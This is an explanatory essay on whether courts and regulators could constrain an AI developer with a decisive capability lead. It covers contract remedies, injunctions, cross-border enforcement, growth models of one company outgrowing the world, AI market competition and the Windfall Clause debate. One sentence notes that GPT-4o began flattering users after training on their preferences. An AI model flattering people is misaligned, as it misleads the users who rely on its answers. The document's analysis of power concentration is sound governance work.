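# Whether legal enforcement can constrain an AI developer that could outcompete its rivals

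## What legal enforcement needs in order to work

Legal enforcement is how courts and regulators make people and companies keep their contracts and obey the law. AI governance researchers ask whether it would still work against a company whose AI systems were far better than anyone else's. The question becomes hard when the leading developer has a decisive lead, meaning a capability advantage large and lasting enough that rivals could not catch up through ordinary competition.

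Suppose a company, DevCo, gains such a lead. It keeps its best model for itself and sells its customers an older one. Years earlier it signed a contract to pay a charity a share of its profits, and now it stops paying. It uses its best model to write software, design drugs and manage investments, and within two years it has taken most of the business of the companies that used to buy from it. Could a court or a regulator do anything about this?

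### Three kinds of conduct

Only the missed payments are certainly illegal, because they are a default, which is a failure to perform a legal obligation. The charity might still lose in court, but it would not have to persuade a judge that companies should keep their contracts.

Withholding, which means keeping a model or its strongest version from customers or rivals while using it oneself, is usually lawful. Guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, states the general rule that any business, "even a monopolist", may choose its business partners. The exceptions are few and unsettled. A dominant firm needs a legitimate business reason to refuse a competitor something it sells to others, or to stop dealing with a competitor. A model that DevCo never offered to anyone doesn't fit either exception well.

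A statute can create a specific duty to give others access. US law, for instance, made local telephone companies open their systems to new entrants. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy blueprint, proposes a similar rule for AI that would bar a model provider from unreasonably discriminating in price, speed or quality among similar users, with the provider itself counted as a user. This rule would cover much of what DevCo does, but it is only a proposal.

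Exclusion, which means driving competitors out of a market, can also happen in the markets where DevCo's customers operate. Whether it is legal depends on the method. The FTC treats a monopoly as legal if a firm wins it through better products, innovation or business skill, but predatory pricing or exclusive supply agreements can make it illegal. If DevCo wins because its model writes better software for less money, it has probably broken no rule.

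Even if every court does its job, legal enforcement cannot constrain conduct that no rule prohibits. Much of the worry about an AI developer gaining a decisive lead concerns such conduct. Faster judges and bigger fines would not help with it, though new rules might.

### The five links

Where a rule does exist, five things have to happen before it changes what DevCo does:

1. An obligation exists.
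2. Someone is entitled to sue over it.
3. That someone detects the breach and proves it.
4. A court or agency orders an adequate remedy in time.
5. Someone carries the order out.

One broken link is enough to defeat the whole chain, and a decisive lead puts strain on all of them.

AI developers already have few legally binding obligations. Much of what they promise in public is a voluntary commitment, which no court or agency can enforce as such. A developer that everybody needs could refuse to sign binding contracts, renegotiate those it had already signed, and lobby against statutes that might replace them.

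Only some people have the right to sue. DevCo's charity can sue because it is the other party to the contract, but the public normally cannot, even if it has more at stake. DevCo could settle with the few who can sue, or outspend them. AI may increase DevCo's advantage over them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents that would go to court themselves, for example to sue a supplier that failed to deliver. If such agents come to do most legal work, a developer that withholds its best model would also be the only one able to use the best litigator.

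Secrecy can make legal claims against a developer hard to prove. A withheld model runs on the developer's own machines, and outsiders may not know that it exists. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, examines this problem for a proposed contract under which a developer would give away part of any extreme profits. To prove its losses from a breach, the claimant would need deep access to the developer's communications and technical information, which the developer might deliberately obscure. The claimant would also have to show that a highly speculative technical claim was more likely true than not. Proof gets easier once the profits appear in the developer's accounts, but by then the developer is at its strongest.

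Speed matters most at the fourth link. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous systems, Perez (2026) concludes that courts and agencies mostly act after an incident, and that they are least equipped to deal with catastrophic harm that unfolds faster than they can act. He also had two AI models from rival laboratories classify public reports of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nothing stopped the system. These incidents were all publicly reported, and few involved systems that act on their own, so the figure is better evidence about everyday enforcement than about a company like DevCo.

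Legal enforcement needs to be fast if the defendant's advantage is growing every month. Some authorities can act quickly. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, under a statute that let it act without asking a court first. Private litigation can take much longer. LinkedIn and the data-scraping company hiQ fought for more than five years over whether LinkedIn could keep hiQ off its site.

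At the fifth link, officials have to act against a company on which their own government may by then depend.

### What a court or agency can order

A remedy is what a court orders once a claimant has proved a wrong. For a broken contract, it is usually money. Expectation damages aim to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other party had kept the contract. If DevCo cuts off a customer who has paid for a year's access to a model, the customer can ordinarily claim what an equivalent service costs elsewhere.

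This calculation fails when the developer has a decisive lead, because the customer can't buy an equivalent elsewhere. The court then has to estimate the profits the customer would have made. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* explains that under English law, a claimant can recover only losses that both sides knew, when they signed, might follow from a breach, and that judges disregard any chance that amounts to "remote speculation". A judge who doubts that AI will transform the economy may treat the largest losses as too speculative to count. If the likely award is smaller than the cost of performing the contract, the developer is better off breaking it, which lawyers call efficient breach.

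Specific performance is a court order to do what the contract promised rather than pay damages. *Expecting Specific Performance* (Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell, 2023) found in surveys and experiments that ordinary people expect courts to give them exactly what they bargained for, but in common-law systems such as England and the United States, specific performance is the exception. *Specific Performance* (Dagan and Heller, 2023) defends the priority given to damages on the ground that the promisor's future self should keep some freedom to change course. This argument seems to carry less weight when the promisor is a corporation. An extract in Open Casebook also offers a good reply. Supervising a reluctant party is expensive, so a claimant whom money would fully compensate would take the money, and a request for performance therefore suggests that damages fall short. DevCo's customers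 are a very clear example, because they want a model that nobody else sells.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A party that disobeys is in contempt of court and faces fines or, for individuals, prison. Regulators can also impose fines for breaking a statute. These fines go to the state, not the victim, and a rich enough company can pay a fixed fine and keep breaking the law.

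When a company needs a licence to operate, the regulator can attach conditions to the licence and suspend it. California suspended the permits of the driverless-taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Delay hurts a suspended company because it can't lawfully start again until it satisfies the regulator. The US government has no general licence for AI models to suspend, and the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI, as Perez notes, disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing of their development.

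### Orders to stop and orders to perform

Courts are much more willing to forbid something than to make a company run a business it does not want to run. The classic English explanation is *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, a 1997 judgment of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reported in Estates Gazette. Argyll had closed a loss-making Safeway supermarket in Sheffield, although its lease obliged it to keep the shop open until 2014. It admitted the breach and agreed to pay damages, but the landlord wanted the shop open. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to keep trading, and the House of Lords reversed that order.

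Lord Hoffmann's reasons against ordering a defendant to run a business apply well to AI. Such an order invites endless disputes about whether the defendant is running the business properly. The court can enforce the order only through contempt, which is too severe for arguments about opening hours and window displays. Vague duties make this worse because the defendant cannot tell what would put it in contempt. Lord Hoffmann also worried that an order could be unfair when obeying it costs the defendant far more than the breach costs the claimant, because the claimant can then demand a huge sum to release the defendant from it.

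If a court ordered DevCo to supply its best model to rivals on reasonable terms, someone would have to decide, month after month, whether the version on offer was the best one, whether it ran fast enough and whether the price was reasonable. DevCo would know far more about each point than the judge. The fairness objection also gets stronger as DevCo's lead grows, because DevCo might lose that lead by complying. An order not to sell a certain product, or not to buy a certain rival, needs much less supervision.

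Whether a court can enforce an order depends more on how easily an outsider can check compliance than on whether the order says "stop". Lord Hoffmann distinguished orders to carry on an activity from orders to achieve a result. A court can check a finished building against the contract, and courts do sometimes order builders to finish. Paying a fixed sum or transferring shares is also a result, while serving customers for ten years is an activity. Courts are reluctant to supervise ongoing conduct, but they have done so in US antitrust cases, where they imposed conduct rules on Microsoft and Google.

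Companies can also find ways around prohibitions. According to Perez, when a US court ordered Apple to permit links from apps to outside payment pages, Apple did so but charged a commission on purchases made through the links and made users go through a warning screen. The trial court held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the company's conduct.

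Even a simple prohibition may be hard to check when it applies to AI models. The FTC ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The order relied on Everalbum's own sworn statement that it had deleted them. A company can quickly copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and an outsider cannot easily confirm that no copy survives.

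### Assets within a state's territory

If DevCo ignores a judgment, the state has to act against the company's property or people. Officials can freeze a bank account, seize and sell property, or arrest a director. They could also occupy a data centre or have its power cut, though Perez finds no AI-specific US law that grants the power to halt a running system. The state can take these steps in its own territory, but elsewhere it needs another state's help.

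Clearview AI, a US company that sells facial recognition to police and other state bodies, illustrates how little a regulator can do without such a hold. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of roughly €100 million for breaking EU data protection law, and the company neither challenged the decisions nor complied with them. France fined it again in May 2023 for not paying the first fine (Fortune, 2024). Solomon (2025), a Greek investigative outlet, explains that Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or legal representatives in the EU, and that no treaty lets EU states collect such fines in the United States. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could expose Clearview's managers to arrest if they travel to Europe. Britain has not collected its £7.5 million fine either.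 *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported in October that the company was still contesting the fine and arguing that an order to delete its data could end its business.

A leading AI developer is easier to find than Clearview, at least at home. It needs very large data centres, a great deal of electricity and specialised staff, none of which it can quickly hide or move. The government of the country where these are located therefore has strong leverage over the company. Other governments can act against whatever the company keeps or earns within their borders, such as local offices, bank accounts and sales. They have less leverage if the developer withholds its model from their country, since a regulator cannot suspend sales that were never made there. Courts also disagree about how far their orders reach. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an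 order that Google remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case.

For a company like DevCo, then, the final step in enforcement depends largely on its home government, which may not want to act. On September 1, 2026, the US Department of Justice filed a statement of interest in the copyright litigation that authors and publishers, including The New York Times, had brought against OpenAI. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) recounts that the department urged the court to reject broad theories of liability for training on copyrighted works, partly because restrictions could weaken the American economy. Such a statement does not bind the judge, and taking a side on copyright is very different from refusing to enforce a judgment. But the department sided with the developers on economic grounds when none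 of them had a decisive lead, and a government that relied on DevCo for its defence or tax revenue would have much stronger reasons to side with it.

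## How far ahead one developer could get

DevCo's decisive lead was an assumption. Researchers disagree about whether a real developer could get that far ahead. On the public record, the best AI model usually loses its place within weeks. Those who think this could change argue that if AI makes research and production grow faster and faster, a lead of a few months could become worth far more than it is today.

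### Why a small lead might grow

Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He writes mainly about countries, discusses companies in an appendix, and calls his conclusions "lightly held".

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, one that starts eight times larger than the other stays eight times larger. Davidson thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work people can do, could break this pattern once robots do the physical work as well. An economy could then spend its output on more chips and robots, which are in effect more workers that produce still more output. Its growth rate would rise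 over time, which he calls superexponential growth. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

His charts use the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets the pace. Under this equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Output would become infinite at a fixed date, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe the period before growth runs into physical limits.

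Suppose two companies follow the same growth path, but one starts a year after the other. If output doubles every year, the leader always produces twice as much as the follower. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months. The table gives both companies' output each time the leader completes a doubling, assuming steady growth within each doubling.

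| Years since the leader started | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.8 |
| 1.75 | 8 | 1.68 | 4.8 |

The follower is exactly one year behind in every row. The ratio rises because more growth happens in a year. It would fall again when the leader reached the limits of its technology, since the follower would reach them a year later. The leader could avoid this by using its temporary advantage to take something the follower couldn't get later. Davidson's example is the energy and materials of the solar system, which a country could claim while it was far ahead. A company might do the same with chip factories or power plants.

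### Trade, resources and copying

The example treats each company as self-sufficient, but real economies trade. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else. With less than half, it would face a larger bloc of countries that could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly push its share above half.

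The leader also needs physical goods that it can't make alone. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere by two-thirds. A country with more than half of the world economy might accept this for a short time, or use the threat of it to get better terms. But other countries can also refuse to trade, and an embargo would hurt the leader most if it came before the leader had built its own supply chain. A supplier like ASML might also be able to wait six months and sell to whoever is in second place. In the discussion of the essay, critics replied that a rich enough leader could buy such a supplier, hire away its staff or go directly to the companies that supply it.

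Davidson worries about copying more than any other objection. Followers can imitate a leader's discoveries instead of making their own. He notes that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with computing power, made similar systems much easier for others to build. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay for, and competitors can take apart robots and chips to copy them. To stop this, a government would have to block its own companies from making very profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the country with the best AI, so much of the new machinery would probably end up abroad.

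Critics of the essay answered that copying might become too slow to matter. Human engineers need months to take apart a product and work out how to make it. If the leader's AI improved its products a hundred times faster than people could, the copy would be obsolete before it went on sale. Leaks would also become rarer if AI systems did the secret research instead of employees. Davidson replied that followers would also have capable AI and could use it to copy faster. Whether they could copy fast enough depends on how far behind their AI would be, and on whether the leader would sell them its own.

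Even a huge economic advantage does not automatically give control over others. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating terms to it. A company is more exposed than a country because its home government can reach its data centres.

### One company against the rest of the world

In the appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson calls it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get ahead by automating AI research first, then protect its position by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals.

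Next, the company would have to turn better thinking into physical production before a rival caught up. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months left. If its machines can build an equal number of new machines every month, its capital doubles nine times, to $512 trillion. If its capital doubles once a year, which is roughly what Davidson expected just after AGI, it ends up with about $1.7 trillion. The outcome depends almost entirely on how quickly machines can build other machines. Davidson later decided that he should have started counting from a more advanced stage, after AI had rapidly improved its own software. This made the scenario more plausible to him, though he still thought it unlikely.

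A company would find it easier than a country to avoid trades that help others catch up, because it can decide centrally what to sell and to whom.

Legal enforcement is one of the obstacles the company faces in Davidson's scenario. It lobbies the government, fights antitrust cases and tries to make officials depend on its services. It would only need to delay those cases until it had enough factories, not win them. But Davidson notes that a government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, since industrial power on this scale can become military power.

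### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Davidson's scenario begins with a monopoly on the best AI, and economists have argued about how likely one is. A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can produce the total output at a lower cost than two firms could by splitting it.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argued that the largest supplier of AI models has an advantage because training a leading model costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs very little. The largest supplier can spread its training costs over the most customers, and one model can serve many industries. Spending on computing power for leading systems had roughly tripled each year, and if this continued, a single model might cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The paper warned that if AI could do all human work, the market for AI models would be the entire economy,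 and whoever controlled it would gain unprecedented power.

Their own record of the market was more reassuring. In September 2023, when they circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that this competition will probably last. They say the fixed cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They estimate that OpenAI might spend $1 billion on training a model and $5 billion on running it, and earn over $10 billion in revenue. These figures are rough and come partly from press speculation, but they suggest that several firms could afford to compete.

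It also costs much less to follow the leading developer than to lead. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth after two years. Performance rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends far less can still build a model nearly as good. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics point out that this figure excludes the research that made the training so cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's methods.

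This is good evidence that rivals can afford to follow the leading developer, but weaker evidence that they can afford to build the best model themselves. If that model cost a trillion dollars, perhaps only one company could pay for it, and the others would still be behind.

Goldstein and Salib's second argument is about network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. They argue that user data now matters little, which weakens the worry that a popular model will collect more data from its users, improve faster and attract still more users. Developers make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This requires well-designed problems and virtual environments for the model to practise in, which a company can build without many users. Too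 much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

Goldstein and Salib accept that only about four companies compete at the top, but they see little sign of the high prices or poor quality expected of a monopoly. In January 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (small pieces of text) for input to its best available model. By August it was selling a better one for $1.25. Customers also have different tastes, and some pay for several models at once. Goldstein and Salib even think a little market power may be useful, because firms innovate more when they can profit from a new model before others copy it. For now, they would not intervene in the industry.

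Their analysis covers AI models and deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing. That omission matters a lot when judging whether one developer could gain a decisive lead. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which developers use to train and run AI. If a leading developer bought most of the available chips, as in Davidson's scenario, cheap training methods would help its rivals much less.

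Goldstein and Salib expect followers to stay about six months behind the leader. Davidson could accept this and still be right that one developer could pull far ahead, because a constant delay produces a growing gap in output when growth accelerates. They therefore disagree more about what could happen during the delay than about its length.

### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

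These figures are for individual models, but a company can stay ahead by replacing its own best model. Epoch AI also lists the record scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI held that record for more than six months with two models, o1-mini from September 2024 and o1 from December, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it at the end of March 2025. OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later.

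Some changes in ranking are also too small to mean much. In Epoch's mid-2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful measure of how quickly cheap substitutes appear. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and seven points.

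A closed model first reached the best open model's current score four months ago. Catching up with today's best closed model could take longer. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an eight-point gap takes about seven months to close.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. On that index, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed GLM-5.2's score about seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

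The gap between countries has been wider. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

All of this evidence comes from models that outsiders can test. A developer may have good commercial reasons to keep its best model private, and it could then be further ahead than any public index shows.

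### What automated AI research could change

Goldstein and Salib's argument about user data does not rule out a feedback loop that needs no users. A developer's best model could design better training methods and practice environments. These would produce a better model, which would do the next round of research faster. Rivals can hire engineers and read published papers, but they can't use a model that its developer keeps to itself.

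Epoch's index rises 14 points a year, so a four-month lead is worth about five points. If automated research made progress ten times faster, the same lead would be worth about 47 points, more than the 35 points between the original GPT-4 (126) and GPT-5.5 Pro (161). The tenfold speed-up is only an illustration. Rivals would also speed up when they automated their own research, and they could catch up if software improvements ran out. Until then, a delay that looks harmless today could leave them several generations behind.

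The index has not shown this kind of acceleration so far. Reasoning models have improved faster than other models, which gained only six points a year, so a new training method did make a large difference. But Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear. This is evidence against a runaway lead at present, though not very strong evidence, because index points do not measure economic output or the speed of research.

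AI can do a large share of a developer's research much faster than people can without speeding up the whole by nearly as much. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project finishes only twice as fast. Experiments still need chips and time to run, and people may still have to decide which results to trust. A developer's figures on how much code its AI writes, or how many tasks it completes, are therefore weak evidence of how quickly its lead is growing. Better evidence would be whether the time between its new generations of models is shrinking, and whether rivals are taking longer to match each one.

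### Three sizes of lead

What a court or regulator can do depends on how large the lead is, and three sizes are worth keeping apart.

A lead of weeks has been normal since 2024. The developer has the best model, but its customers can switch to one that is almost as good, and it needs their money to train its next model. If the developer cut a customer off, the customer would lose money but would rarely go out of business. Such a lead will usually end before a court can rule on anything the developer did with it.

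GPT-4 is the one clear precedent for a lead of a year or more. Korinek and Vipra report that products based on OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023. OpenAI's lead was still not decisive, because the whole market was worth only about $3 billion that year, the model could not do most people's jobs, and OpenAI sold access to it widely. A year's lead could be decisive if AI research had become much faster, or if the developer used the time to buy up the chips its rivals needed. A lawsuit as long as the one between LinkedIn and hiQ would last several times as long as that lead.

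No AI developer has yet dominated the wider economy. To do so, a developer would use its AI to take over so much production in other industries, as DevCo did with its customers' businesses, that governments, suppliers and other companies could no longer easily do without it. It would not need to outproduce the rest of the world, as in Davidson's appendix. If a rival later built an equally good model, the developer would lose its lead in AI but keep the factories, land and companies it had bought in the meantime.

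## The Windfall Clause, a promise to share extreme profits

DevCo's contract with its charity resembles a real proposal, the Windfall Clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extremely large. No developer appears to have signed one, so no court has ruled on it. The arguments about whether a court could enforce it come mostly from its proposers, an AI safety researcher who doubted it, and a law student who tested it against English law.

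### What a developer would promise, and to whom

The developer promises the money to an organisation called the distributor, which spends it for the public's benefit. The distributor is the other party to the contract, so it can sue if the money doesn't arrive. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors: a fund whose expert managers give grants to the projects that do the most good, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that applies AI to the United Nations' development goals. They worry that somebody might corrupt the distributor, so they borrow an idea from Geoffrey Manne, who suggested that a charity's charter could give an outside party the right to sue its managers for straying from the charity's purpose. An outsider with that right might also object if the distributor let a developer pay less than it had promised.

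How much the developer owes each year depends on its pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces that year. The report's brackets are only an illustration. They work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on profits in this bracket | Share of all profits owed at the top of the bracket |
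|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1–10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10–100% | 50% | 47% |

A developer whose profits equal 2% of gross world product would owe about a tenth of those profits. In the report's example, a developer earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion (all in 2010 dollars).

These thresholds are very high. When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits exceeded 0.1% of gross world product. Apple's were about 0.06% in 2018. The report found no company in history that would have reached 1%, the level at which it starts to call profits a windfall. A developer with a lead of a few weeks would owe nothing, and OpenAI would have owed nothing during the year GPT-4 led the field.

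The 1% rate just below the windfall level would raise little money, but it has a legal purpose. A developer that has made small payments for years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding.

Under a formula based on profits, a developer could pull far ahead of its rivals while owing very little. It might want to put everything it earned into research and new factories, and research spending reduces reported profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the accounting rules need more work. They suggest basing the payment on the company's market value instead, since a company can't easily push its own share price down without upsetting its shareholders. But then the company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

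Even a developer that paid in full would keep control of its technology. The Clause would not oblige it to sell its best model to anyone, or to stay out of its customers' markets. The proposal is deliberately limited to who should benefit from advanced AI, and leaves the question of who should control it to others.

### Why a developer might sign early

Signing the clause can have a low expected cost even if the company could one day owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion every year forever. They discount future costs at 10% a year, because companies care less about money due decades from now than money due today, and get an expected cost of $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414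 million in cash that year (also in 2010 dollars).

*The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* argues that a company would start to benefit as soon as it signed. The company could expect to gain goodwill from customers, recruit researchers more easily, and face less risk that a government will seize its assets or tax it heavily. If a windfall would bring a large tax anyway, the paper adds, the company may as well get credit for offering the money first.

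The low expected cost also makes the Clause easier to defend against shareholders who object. Directors of a US company have to act in its interests, and giving away a fortune may look like a breach. But courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, judge a decision by what the directors could reasonably expect when they made it. The report compares the Clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when one valuation put the company at only $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. A shareholder would normally have three years from the signing to sue, and later payments would not restart that period, so anyone who waited for the windfall before objecting would probably be too late.

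Signing becomes less attractive as a windfall becomes more likely, because the expected cost rises. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that signing is evidence that a company doesn't expect a windfall soon. A company with a decisive lead would therefore have the least reason to sign, even though it would have the most profit to share.

A mathematical model supports signing a windfall clause before any developer has a clear lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends an earlier model in which developers race to build a very powerful AI and can move faster by taking less care over safety. When no developer is clearly ahead, there is often a clause that raises every developer's expected payoff and, in theory, guarantees full safety. Developers have less reason to cut corners if the winner keeps less of the prize. According to the paper, however, each developer must want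 to join no matter who else has joined, and must trust the others to pay. That trust depends largely on whether somebody can force them to pay.

### What the report proposes for enforcement

O'Keefe and colleagues think a Windfall Clause would be a binding contract in the United States. American courts have traditionally favoured charities that sue over promised gifts. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of US contract law, a charity can enforce such a gift without proving that it acted on the promise. California and New York do require some action, but setting up an organisation to receive the money should be enough.

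The paper then considers three ways a developer might try to avoid payment. It could book the profits in a subsidiary, so the contract should count the whole group's profits together. It could pay everything out to shareholders first, but a company can lawfully pay dividends only from what remains after its debts. Or it could sell its AI to a company that never signed. The paper argues that this would make little business sense, because if the AI is worth $3 trillion to the developer, the developer should not accept less than that for it. The sale price would count towards the developer's profits, so the distributor would still get its share.

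This last answer is weaker than the other two, because it assumes that buyer and seller both know what the AI is worth.

A developer might also defy the contract. The report acknowledges that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. It suggests choosing courts in countries with strong legal institutions, making the developer pay the distributor's lawyers, and giving the distributor a stake in the company. It also suggests giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the developer in litigation, so that the developer would not have that advantage alone. But a developer willing to default on the payments would presumably also withhold the AI, and the distributor would have to sue for access without its help.

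*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the short conference version of the proposal, concedes that the Clause probably cannot deal on its own with a company that deliberately breaks its legal commitments.

### Leike's critique

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could write a strong enough clause. He explained why in 2020, and Cullen O'Keefe, the report's lead author, published the critique with Leike's permission in a forum post, *Jan Leike* (Cullen, 2022).

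Suppose a company that has signed the Clause makes $11 trillion in a year. Leike reasons that the company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the Clause for that year alone, preferably without losing too much credibility. He says big internet companies already do this with their taxes. The Clause's drafters have to anticipate the search for loopholes many years earlier, before there is any windfall to pay for the work. Even if they spent $10 million, which Leike calls an insanely high budget, the company could spend a million times as much.

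Leike admits he made these numbers up, so he looked for real legal fights that were as lopsided. In one of the largest cases in history, US states sued the tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, and the companies ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years. The states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. If the states had outspent the companies by a million to one, the companies would have spent only about $8,000 on their defense.

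His other example comes much closer. In 1990, McDonald's sued two campaigners in England for libel over leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals. The campaigners, a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker, got no legal aid, represented themselves, and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. They couldn't present some of their witnesses because they couldn't afford the plane tickets. They lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair. Even here the spending ratio was below 1,000 to one. Leike doubts that a much more lopsided case has ever reached a court, since the richer side can probably keep such disputes out of court. So nobody knows whether the legal system would still work at a million to one.

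The $10 trillion figure assumes a clause that takes nearly all of a company's profits. Under the report's brackets, a company that earned $11 trillion in a $100 trillion world economy would owe about $2.3 trillion. It could still spend up to that amount on avoiding payment, or 230,000 times a $10 million drafting budget, so the lower figure doesn't solve the Clause's enforcement problem.

The comparison with past cases is less convincing. Leike's ratio compares the cost of drafting a contract with the cost of attacking it decades later, whereas the tobacco companies and the states were spending money on the same fight at the same time. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out to Leike that a distributor can also hire lawyers once the fight begins. The beneficiaries would have trillions of dollars at stake too, Ngo argued, so they would have the same incentive to spend if they could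 raise the money. The tobacco case suggests that they could. The states' legal bill was so large because their lawyers earned incentive fees, so the money at stake in effect funded the case.

### Replies to Leike

In the discussion under Cullen's post, Brad West replied that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars helps very little, and the outcome depends on the judge and the facts. This seems right about a trial, but Leike worried mainly about loopholes. A company can also spend its billions on reorganising itself, lobbying for a new law or buying out its opponents, and the returns on that spending may diminish more slowly. A developer with a much better AI than anyone else's might even find good legal arguments that no human lawyer would have thought of.

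Paolo Bova, another commenter, asked who would oppose the company. He thought an AI that could produce such profits would probably make the whole economy much larger, so governments and other companies would also be richer, and some might pay to defend the Clause. He was very unsure, because companies have sometimes become far richer than some states, and a government benefiting from AI might not care much about the Clause.

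O'Keefe said he was "not very sold" on Leike's critique, partly for Bova's reason. In his view, much depends on the number of recipients. If millions of people each had a small claim, they would struggle to organise a lawsuit, though class actions might help. A single recipient, or a handful, would get the whole benefit of a successful case and so would have good reason to pay for one. He also strongly favours making the developer cover the legal costs of those who enforce the Clause.

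His other suggestions come from lending. Lenders often make a borrower accept conditions, called covenants, about how it keeps its accounts, what losses it will compensate and where it is legally based. A covenant about the developer's legal base would be especially useful here, because the distributor needs the developer to stay within reach of a court that will enforce the contract.

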